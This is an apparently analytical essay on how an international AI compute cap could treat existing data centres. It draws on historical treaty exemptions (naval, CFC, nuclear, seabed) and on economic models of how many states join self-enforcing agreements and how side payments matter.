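The treaty did not limit how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states could have. The world had somewhat under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to around 12,000, but that owes more to agreements between Washington and Moscow, and to the end of the Cold War, than to Article VI. When the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the states without weapons gave up their best source of pressure, the threat to let it lapse. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons grew partly out of their frustration.

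The treaty has, however, worked well as a limit on everybody else. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Some countries would have held back anyway, because they had American protection or could not afford a programme, but the exemption clearly did not stop the rule from working for the countries outside it.

### Pioneer investors on the seabed

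In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, a principle its members reaffirmed in 1994. Before the Law of the Sea Convention was adopted, France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four groups of mostly Western companies were spending money to find lumps of metal ore on the floors of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The convention would put those sites under the International Seabed Authority, which would also limit how much metal seabed mines could produce, to protect countries that mined on land. The investors wanted to be sure they could keep the sites they had explored.

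The conference gave them Resolution II, adopted with the convention in April 1982. To count as a "pioneer investor", a company or state had to have spent at least $30 million, in 1982 dollars, by 1 January 1983, at least a tenth of it on surveying a particular area. Developing countries had until 1 January 1985. A pioneer got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority over other applicants when the authority allocated the permitted production.

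In return for this right, pioneers had to hand back half of their area in stages over eight years. Each also had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and one of the two sites was reserved for the authority's own mining company and for developing countries. States without the technology to look for ore therefore got sites that someone else had paid to explore.

Resolution II is unusual in measuring an investor's stake by money already spent. Past spending is a poor guide to what an owner can still lose, on the seabed as with chips, but accountants can check it, and nobody in 1982 could say what any of the sites was worth. The choice of cutoff date was riskier because it fell eight months after the conference adopted the resolution, which gave an investor that was a few million dollars short time to spend the difference.

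The offer failed to win over the United States, the country with the most at stake. It voted against the convention in 1982, mainly because it objected to the convention's production limits, technology-sharing rules and plans for how the authority would make decisions. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered as pioneers in 1987, but the four company groups never did. China, South Korea, and a group of East European states and Cuba followed in the 1990s, after the commission preparing the new authority had relaxed the deadlines.

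The investors later gained more than Resolution II had given them. A 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed rules to bring in the industrial countries and dropped the production limits. It could take effect only once 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven of those that Resolution II had named as homes of investors. The states originally listed because their investors deserved compensation could therefore block the agreement together by refusing to accept it.

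The pioneers' temporary priority has lasted a long time. From 2001 the authority replaced their claims with 15-year exploration contracts, which it has since extended more than once. The Metals Company also explores some of the reserved sites with Nauru and Tonga. The International Seabed Authority's *Selected Decisions and Documents 30th Session* (2026) describes the authority's membership as almost universal, though the United States is still not a member. Nobody has yet mined the sites commercially, so the effect of the exemption on a working limit is unknown.

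### Which cut-off rules did the least damage?

| | *Mutsu*, 1922 | CFC plants, 1987 | Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Seabed sites, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a state needed by the cut-off | A ship on the agreed list | A contract or construction, and a law | A nuclear explosion | $30 million of spending |
| Timing of the cut-off | Settled in the talks | Contract: day of adoption. Law: over eight months earlier | 18 months before signing began | Eight months after adoption |
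| Did the exemption expire? | Yes, with the ship's retirement or the treaty | Yes, as the cuts reached zero | No | In theory; contracts continue |
| What others got | Matching ships for rivals; a freeze on Pacific bases | More time, later money | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament | Reserved sites |
| Did the limit work? | For battleships, until 1936 | Yes | Yes for most non-holders, not for the five | Production limit dropped before any mining |

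The Montreal rule did the least damage relative to what it achieved. It kept a major producer in the treaty, and the exempted output shrank along with everyone else's. The nuclear rule was equally hard to cheat, but it had no ceiling or end date, and half a century later it is still the main complaint against the nuclear treaty.

A cut-off based on intentions is the easiest to exploit. Britain could order four battleships without meaning to build them, and a negotiator in 1921 could not easily prove that. Cut-offs based on laws already passed or explosions that had already happened were much harder to exploit. A cut-off based on spending falls in between, because spending is expensive to fake but a rich investor can spend quickly.

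The cases also differ in whether one exemption led to others. When Japan kept a battleship, the United States and Britain each demanded two, because countries that might fight each other compare battleships. When the Soviet Union kept its CFC plants, hardly anyone asked for more plants to match them, because the plants posed no military threat. AI compute is probably closer to battleships in this respect, at least for the United States and China, so an exemption for one could lead the other to demand its own.

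Compensation for outsiders seems to have mattered most when they could check that they had received it. Japan's acceptance of a smaller fleet depended partly on the freeze on new American and British bases in much of the Pacific. Warren reported from Tokyo, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, that the government would yield on the fleet ratio as part of a wider settlement that covered fortifications. It is much easier to hold governments to a freeze on bases than to a promise to negotiate in good faith, because anyone can see whether a base is growing.

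### Agreements without such a clause

These four cases may prove little, because they were all chosen for having an exemption. They leave out treaties that collapsed over an exemption and treaties that managed without one. Even in these four, the exemption may not have been why the investor states joined. The December cable in Papers Past described Japan as accepting the ratio unconditionally and pleading separately to keep the *Mutsu*, but Navy General Board says that Japan had made keeping the ship non-negotiable. If the cable is right, Hughes might have got his original plan by waiting. The seabed case also shows that a generous exemption can fail to bring in the state it was meant for.

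The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the clearest counterexample. It did not let states keep chemical weapons they had made before a certain date. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks, together about 68,000 tonnes, and both agreed to destroy everything. The treaty was flexible about timing instead. The original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Neither army still had much use for the weapons, though, so they were easier to give up than the newest data centres would be for most governments.

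That explanation doesn't work for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, three months after the Montreal Protocol. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. Many were recent and expensive. The first American Pershing II missiles, for example, had arrived in West Germany only four years before the treaty. Neither country could keep any missile of the banned ranges, however new, but each could remove and reuse the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the rest. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and accepted this because the treaty removed American missiles that could have hit its territory within minutes.

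## How could a compute cap treat data centres already built or under construction?

A compute cap could let owners keep their data centres and limit only how they use them, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for paying customers. Two of the most detailed proposals for AI rely on this. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such option for the missiles they destroyed under their 1987 treaty, because missiles have no everyday use. Negotiators could also set the cap above all existing computing capacity, exempt data centres that meet a cut-off date, give some countries longer to comply, or pay owners to give up their chips. Governments have not tried any of these options for AI, so the evidence comes from published designs, simple arithmetic and local bans on data centres in the United States.

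### Six options

| Option | Who gains most | What inspectors would check | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit above what exists | All current owners, and latecomers who can build up to the limit | The largest new sites or training runs | High, since little changes at first |
| Exempt installed chips | Countries that built early | All existing chips once, then every new chip | High, unless the treaty also limits training |
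| Exempt sites under construction | Countries halfway through building | When work began and how much was planned | Higher still, and it grows if builders rush |
| Allow existing models but no larger training runs | Owners with customers, and developers of today's best models | What the chips are doing | Lower, but a country that quits could start training quickly |
| Give some countries longer | Late builders | Different rules in different places, and any movement between them | Depends on the countries and the delay |
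| Buy chips out | Owners whose chips are losing value | Removal and destruction | Lowest, if nobody replaces the chips |

Exempting installed chips would suit the United States best. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a freeze would preserve that ratio.

This exemption also helps inspectors, because a country that may keep only the chips it declares on joining has a reason to declare them all. If it had to scrap half, it would have a reason to hide some. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one search would be enough if inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and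 missed all four below that size.

Any exemption for chips needs a rule on replacements. If owners can swap each chip for a newer one, the fleet becomes more powerful every year without getting any larger.

If owners are allowed to run existing models, inspection is harder, because inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools for this, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are not yet good enough for a treaty. A cruder method would be for inspectors to make owners connect their chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does.

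Giving some countries a longer timetable could do harm even if they have few chips, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Even at threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a country with two extra years could use the same compute to train a model that would need nine times as much today. Developers from other countries would also want to rent its chips for training runs that were illegal at home, so the treaty would have to bar them from doing so.

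A buy-out removes the most risk and costs the most. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would have cost roughly $630 billion new, though many are other models and all are losing value. If governments promised to refund the purchase price, companies could keep building at no risk until the buy-out. Paying the chips' market value instead would avoid most of that problem.

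### Three cut-off rules, in gigawatts

Suppose the world has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres running, 15 under construction and 30 announced. (A gigawatt can power roughly a million H100s.) If a cap exempts only the running data centres, the ceiling is 20 gigawatts. Also exempting those under construction raises it to 35, and including announced projects raises it to 65, more than three times the capacity now running. The table divides these totals among three invented countries.

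| What the cap exempts | Early builder | Country halfway through building | Latecomer | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sites | 16 GW (80%) | 4 GW (20%) | 0 GW | 20 GW |
| Running sites and those under construction | 21 GW (60%) | 13 GW (37%) | 1 GW (3%) | 35 GW |
| All of these and announced projects | 30 GW (46%) | 22 GW (34%) | 13 GW (20%) | 65 GW |

The latecomer gets nothing under the strictest rule and a fifth of the total under the loosest. A poor country that wants a fair share would therefore have reason to support the weakest cap, unless negotiators found another way to divide a smaller total.

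The highest ceiling might not restrict anyone for years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from first plans to a working product, and that uncertain returns will push investors towards smaller steps. Some of the 30 announced gigawatts would probably never get built even without a treaty.

Gigawatts are convenient for an example but would be a poor unit for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power goes to computing other than AI. If the cap covered the power used by all data centres, a country could fill its ordinary data centres with AI chips without exceeding it. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so AI computing could grow under a fixed power cap. Inspectors would do better to count AI chips and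 weight them by speed.

### The rush before a cut-off

A future cut-off date gives builders a reason to start before it. Suppose governments announce in January that they will exempt any site under construction by December. If companies start building half of the announced capacity by then, the ceiling rises from 35 gigawatts to 50 before the cap takes effect.

Breaking ground is cheap compared with what an exemption could be worth. If the early work on a site costs $400 million, and an exempt site would be worth $4 billion more than one started too late to qualify, starting early pays off if the chance of a cap is above 10%. A smaller chance would be enough for a company that planned to build there anyway. Governments would have little reason to stop companies from starting early, since each would expect its rivals to allow it too.

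American cities have begun to write cut-off rules of this kind. In June 2026 Charlotte's city council paused new data centres for 150 days but exempted projects with valid building permits and complete applications (The Real Deal, *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days*, 2026). In Seattle, two large projects entered the permit process just before a moratorium took effect that summer (Krieg, *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*, 2026). The developers seem to have rushed to apply before it began, though they may have planned to apply then anyway. New York State's July moratorium was stricter and halted $10 billion of development (Bisnow, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026).

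Local data centre bans are small, and a developer can usually build elsewhere. More than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Developers could not avoid a worldwide cap by moving, so the rush to build before it took effect could be much bigger.

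Negotiators could prevent most of this by choosing a date that has already passed, as the drafters of the Soviet exemption did when they required a law from the year before. Old satellite images would show whether work on a large site had begun by then. But some builders who did not know a cap was coming would lose their exemption.

Alternatively, the treaty could exempt only chips installed by the cutoff date. A company can start construction at short notice, but it can't get a million extra chips if the few factories that make them are already busy. If the treaty did exempt sites under construction, a deadline for finishing them would deter companies from breaking ground only to qualify.

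There could be a similar rush to train models. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep using a model of any size if its developer had trained it before the agreement took effect, so developers would want to finish the largest run they could before that date. The draft's lower ceiling on further training of existing models would reduce the advantage of doing this but not remove it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

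Scher and colleagues at the institute propose treating existing hardware generously while nearly halting frontier training. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would register every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. They set the threshold this low because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. Large data centres would stay where they are, with the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

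Chips in these data centres could keep running existing models and doing other approved work. Scher and colleagues think chips with reliable built-in monitoring are probably two to five years away, so inspectors would at first need continuous access to the buildings. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the AI chips off. An investor state could therefore join to keep its chips running and still have to leave some idle. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but that would make it harder to tell what those sites were doing.

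The United States and China would have most of the control. Each could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body, and other members would need that body's approval to move chips, even within their own borders. The Emirates could keep their data centres, but would have much less say over them than they do now.

Even so, the exemption could attract members, because the draft denies outsiders the right to own or operate AI chips at this scale. A government that later left might lose the chips it had joined to protect. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would have to give 12 months' notice, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

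The draft agreement also allows limits on the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues would leave room for replacements and modest growth, but not for a stockpile that would let a country race ahead after leaving the agreement. They note that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Their plan doesn't require governments to own the chips, so governments may not need to buy many.

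### Moving compute to other work

Under the research cap that Larsen and Dean propose, all hardware would stay in use. The company in their example would cut the share of its compute spent on research into new capabilities from 64% to about 19%. The share for serving customers would rise from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safety research and safeguards would each rise from 4% to 11%. A cap at the 15% they suggest would shift slightly more compute away from capabilities research. Data centre owners could be almost indifferent to the cap, as long as enough customers wanted the extra capacity and developers could still pay their rent.

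Companies would log and classify every job on their chips to produce the figures for auditors, and might publish the totals every two weeks. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%. Hidden chips would be a bigger problem. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

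Some idea of the effect comes from a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses. It makes software progress proportional to

*(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If research compute fell from 64% of the total to 15% and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about half. AI systems now do part of the labour, and they use the same compute, so the real slowdown could be larger. But a limit on the share allows more research compute as the total grows. If a company's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, 15% of it would match its original research compute after about 18 months, though that is still far less than it would have had without the cap.

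*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute, which would not loosen in this way. Another option is to make companies do their AI research with older models. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate that as about as good as a compute cap or slightly worse, and would ideally use both. Neither option would require anyone to switch chips off.

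A share limit would also let the United States keep most of its advantage. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, American companies limited to using 15% of their compute for research would have 1.35 units, while China would have 0.64 if it used 64% of its single unit. However, Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute and the United States would not. If five American companies split the 1.35 units equally, each would have only 0.27.

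Larsen and Dean think the extra year the rule might provide would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

### Does sparing existing chips defeat the purpose?

Better algorithms let the same chips train stronger models, so AI would keep improving even if the world's hardware were frozen. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed for 100 days performs about 4×10^26 FLOP, a little less than Grok 4's training run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same run three years later would be equivalent to more than 10^28 FLOP today, over 20 times Grok 4. Chip failures would not offset this, because even if half of the exempt chips had failed after four years, algorithms would at that rate be 81 times as efficient.

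A freeze might also slow algorithmic progress, but researchers disagree about how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute past innovations needed and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Tadepalli's model gives compute a much larger role. Both could be partly right, because many good ideas need few chips to develop, but a company with more chips can test more ideas and find the good ones sooner.

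Existing chips also shorten breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a country needs to carry out a banned activity once it decides to break the rules openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty, a country could quickly start a banned run on the chips it kept, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if every country had dismantled its chips and chip factories. They accept this danger because they think a stricter treaty would be harder to agree on, and they rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

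Supporters of an exemption can argue that no country with a lot of chips would join without one. The missile treaty is evidence against that as a general rule, but neither side had to switch off services that its citizens used every day. The argument is convincing as a reason to let owners keep their chips, but much less so as a reason to let them train larger models, because an owner that can still serve customers keeps most of the chips' value. The case for exempting sites under construction is weaker than for finished ones, especially if nobody has bought the chips yet.

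To keep pace with algorithms that improve threefold a year, even Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after the second. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters small enough to fit under a desk, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

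## Do unequal stakes make a broad agreement easier or harder?

Unequal stakes usually make a broad agreement harder when every state has to bear its own costs, but they can make one easier when the states that gain most are able to pay the others. Economists reached this result over about thirty years of modelling environmental treaties. It applies only partly to a compute cap, because most of the models leave out military rivalry and treat each state as a single rational actor. Experiments with people offer a partial check, but they are few and small, and many of the participants were students.

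### How many states would sign?

No court can make a state join a compute cap or stop it from leaving, so the cap would have to be self-enforcing, which means no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used those two conditions to work out how many countries would sign a treaty and how much it would achieve.

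In a simple version of his model, all countries are alike and each has the payoff

*wQ − cq²/2*

where Q is the total restraint by all countries, q is the country's own restraint, w is what it gains from each unit of restraint by anyone, and c sets how fast its own costs rise. For a compute cap, a unit of restraint would be some amount of frontier training that a country gives up. The cost depends on the square of q, so the second half of a cut costs three times as much as the first half.

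A country acting alone restrains itself until another unit of restraint would do it more harm than good, at q = w/c. Members of an agreement also count each other's gains, so with k members, each restrains itself k times as much. Outsiders stay at w/c and still benefit from the members' restraint.

If one member left and went back to w/c, it would save w²(k² − 1)/2c. But total restraint would fall, partly because the leaver would restrain itself less and partly because the other members would no longer count its gains and would each do a little less. The leaver's loss from this fall would be 2w²(k − 1)/c. Staying is worthwhile if the loss is at least as big as the saving, which simplifies to k ≤ 3. An agreement of four or more collapses because the saving grows roughly with the square of the membership and the loss only in proportion to it.

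In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO, Barrett gives an example with ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25:

| Members | Restraint by each member | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
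| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | none | 200,000 |

The third country is just willing to join, since it gets 4,600 whether it joins or not. A fourth would stay out, since it would get 6,200 outside the treaty and 5,600 as a member. The three-member treaty closes about 12% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. With a hundred countries, the treaty would still have three members, and by the same formulas it would close only about 0.1% of the gap.

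The figure of three members depends on the shape of the payoffs. With other shapes, Barrett finds that an agreement could have anywhere from no members to every country. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he finds that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 could cooperate on others.

He finds more generally that when many countries share a problem, most of them sign a treaty only if it adds little to what they would have done anyway. This is because members can punish a deserter only by doing less themselves. When there are many members, losing one hardly changes what is best for the rest, so they cut back very little and the deserter is barely worse off.

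Repeated dealings help less than one might hope. Countries could threaten to end all cooperation forever if anyone cheats. In Barrett's example, that threat would hold together an agreement of any size, as long as countries gave next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's. But the threat is hard to believe, because once a country had cheated, everyone would be better off forgiving it and cooperating again.

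Barrett argues in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* that the Montreal Protocol probably fits the theory, even though nearly every country joined and the cuts were severe. A 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion, so it had good reason to stop using CFCs whatever other countries did.

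A country that capped only its own training compute would remove little of the danger if its rivals carried on, so almost all of the gain from a cap would have to come from cooperation. Barrett's model gives small agreements under those conditions. Still, many real treaties have far more than three members, and Harstad (2024) mentions this in *The Politics of Global Public Goods* as a reason economists have kept extending the model.

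### What changes when states differ

Barrett's model assumes that all countries are identical. For a long time, most economists assumed that differences between countries would make agreements even smaller unless some members paid others. A treaty's members keep their total cost lowest by placing restraint where it costs least. Some members then do a great deal for everyone else's benefit, and those members leave.

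Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, tested that assumption by giving every country in Barrett's model its own share of the benefits and its own cost slope, meaning how steeply its costs rise as it does more. Without payments, a member stays if

*2 × its cost slope × (the sum of 1/slope for the other members) ≥ (the other members' benefits ÷ its own benefits)²*

The left side is large when restraint burdens the other members much less than this one. The right side is small when this member gets much of the benefit. If all k members are alike, the condition becomes 2(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)², which again allows at most three members.

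An agreement has fewer than three members if the countries with the most to gain also have the steepest costs. The same is true if countries differ only in their benefits or only in their costs, unless three similar countries form it. The agreement can be large only if the countries with the most to gain also have low costs. In one of Finus and McGinty's examples, two of ten countries get 43% and 41% of the benefits, and their costs rise less than a thousandth as steeply as the others'. All ten stay in without any payments and achieve about 2.4 times as much restraint as they would without a treaty.

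That example is extreme, and milder differences may have little effect. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), whose model has only two types of country, also found that agreements with more than three members could be stable without payments. But Finus and McGinty report that those agreements achieved little and that smaller ones could do better.

Payments between countries change the results a great deal. Researchers usually assume that each member gets what it would have if it left, plus a share of whatever remains. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 non-identical countries on those terms. When benefits and costs were of similar size, stable agreements closed 47% of the emissions gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% for identical countries. In *International cooperation for sale* (2001), Barrett similarly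 concluded that payments do little among similar countries, but that when countries differ strongly, those with a lot to gain can pay the others to join.

In *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) found that with payments, cooperation grows as countries become more unequal in the damage they suffer, but not as they become more unequal in costs. Finus and McGinty also found that unequal benefits help. If one country has 65% of the benefits and another has 30%, payments can keep every country in the agreement, whatever their costs. If all countries benefit equally, the agreement includes only three.

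| How countries differ | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Three members | Three members |
| Only in costs | Usually fewer than three | Three |
| Only in benefits | Usually fewer than three | Three or more, and possibly all |
| Those that gain most have steep costs | Fewer than three | Three or more, and possibly all |
| Those that gain most have low costs | Possibly all | Three or more, and possibly all |

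Unequal costs have so little effect because each country, even without a treaty, restrains itself until one more unit of restraint would cost it as much as it gains. If all countries gain equally, the next unit costs the same everywhere, even if that cost rises much more slowly in some countries than in others, so treaty members can't save anything by moving a little restraint from one country to another. If their gains differ, the next unit costs less in countries that gain less from restraint. Members can then save money by moving restraint to those countries, and outsiders get no part of that saving.

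This is a little discouraging for a compute cap, since investor and non-investor states differ mainly in their costs. That difference alone would not make a broad agreement more stable, even with payments, but a difference in how much states fear a catastrophe could.

Finus and McGinty's slope measures how fast a state's cost rises with each unit of restraint. On that measure, the states with the most chips have the lowest costs, even though public investment raises the total that a state could lose. The United States could give up one very large training run and still have plenty of compute. A country with a single cluster might have to close it to give up the same amount, and a country without chips has nothing to give up.

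So a broad agreement without payments would need the United States and China to be the states that gain most from safety. They might be, because if a catastrophe reduced every country's output by the same proportion, the United States would get roughly a quarter of the benefits of preventing it, and China about a sixth. But President Trump has called the existential threat a hoax, and other states would have to pay a state that has most of the chips and little fear of AI.

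Even if both governments took the danger seriously, their shares of the benefits would be a quarter and a sixth, far below the 65% and 30% in Finus and McGinty's example. Under Finus and McGinty's formula, benefits spread this widely would not keep every country in an agreement, even with payments.

### Ten states and one investor

In the models above, states can restrain themselves by degrees. Some decisions about compute are closer to all or nothing, such as whether to stop training larger models. Suppose ten states would each gain 3 if one of them, the only investor, stopped. The investor would also lose 10 by stopping.

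Without payments from the other states, the investor refuses, because it would gain 3 and lose 10. The ten states together would gain 30, so all of them could be better off if the other nine helped cover the investor's loss. If eight of the nine non-investor states pay 0.9 each, the investor receives 7.2. With its own gain of 3, that comes to 10.2, which exceeds its loss of 10, so it accepts. Each payer is left with a gain of 2.1, and the ninth non-investor state gains 3 without paying.

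If one payer drops out, the investor gets 6.3 in payments and 9.3 in total, so it refuses. The state that dropped out then loses 3 to save 0.9. The ninth state has no reason to join, since the deal works without it. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing in Barrett's sense, with nine of the ten states as members.

The coalition has so many members because the investor's choice is all or nothing. In Finus and McGinty's model, where losing one payer reduces restraint only a little, a single investor could keep at most two equal payers. Whether a broad coalition could pay for a compute cap may therefore depend on how the deal is written. States have a reason to pay if the investor promises to stop completely once enough of them have paid, but they have a reason to let others pay if it promises only to slow down in proportion to the money.

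One weakness of the deal, however, is that a payer could leave and expect the others to cover for it. If one left, the other seven could save the deal by paying 1.03 each, and each would still come out ahead by almost 2. More payers could leave in the same way until only three remained, paying about 2.4 each. Two would not be enough, because each would have to pay 3.5 for a gain of 3. With three payers the investor would still stop, but every state would want to be one of the six that pay nothing, and they might spend years waiting for each other to pay.

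Barrett found this problem in his FAO report, where rich countries pay poor ones to protect endangered species and every donor benefits from whatever the others pay for. The number of donors that could sustain full funding ranged from none to 71, depending on the cost and value of the protection. It was high only when donors gained very little by acting together.

A treaty can deal with this by making its own collapse automatic or at least easy. The best example is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911. Seals bred on Russian and American land, but Canadian and Japanese ships were killing so many at sea that they had nearly died out. Canada and Japan agreed to stop in return for a share of the Russian and American land harvest, which the 1957 version of the treaty set at 15% of the pelts. If a member broke the rules and the members couldn't agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice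 to end the whole treaty. All four would then have returned to unrestricted hunting, so each had a strong reason to comply.

The fur seal treaty is good evidence that unequal states can make a deal with payments work. But it had only four members, and the payments came from the seal harvest. Members' officials could also board each other's ships to look for pelts, which is easier than finding out what a chip is computing.

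Payments also affect how states behave before the deal. Harstad points out that a state expecting payment has a reason to bargain harder, or to send negotiators who dislike the agreement. In the example, the investor needs 7 but the other nine would pay up to 27, so the investor could insist that stopping would cost it 20 or 25, and the others would find that claim hard to check.

Preparing for a limit can be a disadvantage too. In *On International Cooperation*, also from 2024, Harstad explains that a country with plenty of renewable energy may get a stricter emissions limit because it can cut cheaply. Countries that foresee this invest less in renewables. By the same logic, a government that slowed its chip purchases to prepare for a cap might get a smaller allowance than one that kept buying.

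The example also leaves out rivalry. If stopping would let a competitor overtake the investor, and the investor counted that as a further loss of 20, its total loss would be 30. That equals the combined gain of all ten states, so no payment could leave everyone better off unless the rival stopped as well.

Cheating is another problem, since an investor state that took the money and kept training in secret would gain 7.2 and lose nothing unless it was caught. The others could pay in instalments, one after each inspection. But Harstad notes that a treaty is harder to sustain when equipment makes breaking it more profitable, so members may have to limit the equipment itself, here the chips.

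Doubt about the risk could prevent a deal. If each of the nine non-investor states valued the investor's restraint at 0.7 instead of 3, together they could offer at most 6.3, less than the 7 the investor needs. If the investor itself saw no danger, it would need 10. Most governments without compute have shown little interest in a cap so far, so the assumption that they value restraint at 3 may be the least realistic part of the example.

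### Does the least willing state set the terms?

Political scientists are more pessimistic about unequal stakes. In a 1980 study of fishing in the north-east Atlantic, Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". If an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and they judge it only on its own merits, it can't go further than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

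Suppose nine states would accept a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per training run and a tenth state won't go below 10^27. If all ten have to agree, the ceiling is 10^27. Unequal stakes make a low ceiling harder to agree on because they widen the differences in what states will accept, and the most reluctant state sets the limit.

But Underdal's rule holds only without side payments, because with them states no longer judge the ceiling on its own merits. It also applies only to parties whose consent the others need. The other nine states can go ahead without the tenth if it is Moldova, but if it is the United States, where most AI compute is, a ceiling that binds everybody else would achieve very little. Because chips are so concentrated, a cap could be effective without the consent of most governments, but a very few governments have something close to a veto.

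A related worry is that a treaty can't have both many members and strict terms. Harstad's examples are the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Under Kyoto, 37 countries accepted binding emissions cuts. Paris has 195 signatories, but each chooses its own target, which isn't binding.

In Harstad's simplest model of the choice, whether keen states do better with a strict treaty or a broad, mild one depends on how many reluctant states would join. Suppose a member gains 1 from each unit of restraint by another member and loses x²/2 from x units of its own. Ten keen states are willing to do 2 units each, but reluctant states will do only 1. A strict treaty among the ten gives each of them 9 × 2 − 2 = 16. A mild treaty that requires 1 unit from everyone is better for the keen states only if at least eight reluctant states join. With eight, each keen state gets 17 × 1 − 0.5 = 16.5.

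Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt identical policies, and that it disappears for a broad class of problems if terms can differ. In the example, the ten keen states could do 2 units each and the eight reluctant ones 1 unit each. Each keen state would then get 9 × 2 + 8 × 1 − 2 = 24, which is much better than under either uniform treaty.

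Giving states different terms works well for greenhouse gases, because cutting a tonne of emissions has the same effect anywhere. It may not work for a cap on the compute used to train any one model. If a single model trained above a certain size could cause a catastrophe, a looser cap for one reluctant state would expose everyone to the danger the other states had made sacrifices to avoid. Members could still pay different amounts, join at different times or bear different shares of inspection costs. A cap on total compute leaves more room for different terms, because less compute in one country can partly make up for more in another.

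A mild treaty can also do well by attracting more members. In another of Harstad's models, a treaty is stricter when members give more weight to each other's gains. Only three join if members count each other's gains in full, but the treaty can hold 21 if they give those gains a tenth of the weight. With the same costs and benefits as above, each member does 2 units in both cases, because having more members makes up for giving less weight to each one's gains. The larger membership raises each member's payoff from 2 to 38.

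But that needs 21 countries whose restraint matters, and frontier compute has far fewer. If only five states had enough chips to count, a weight of a tenth would produce 0.4 units from each and a payoff of about 1.5, worse than the strict treaty among three. A weight of one half would bring in all five at 2 units each and give them a payoff of 6. For compute, modest terms are worth offering to win over a few more large owners, but not just to get a long list of signatories.

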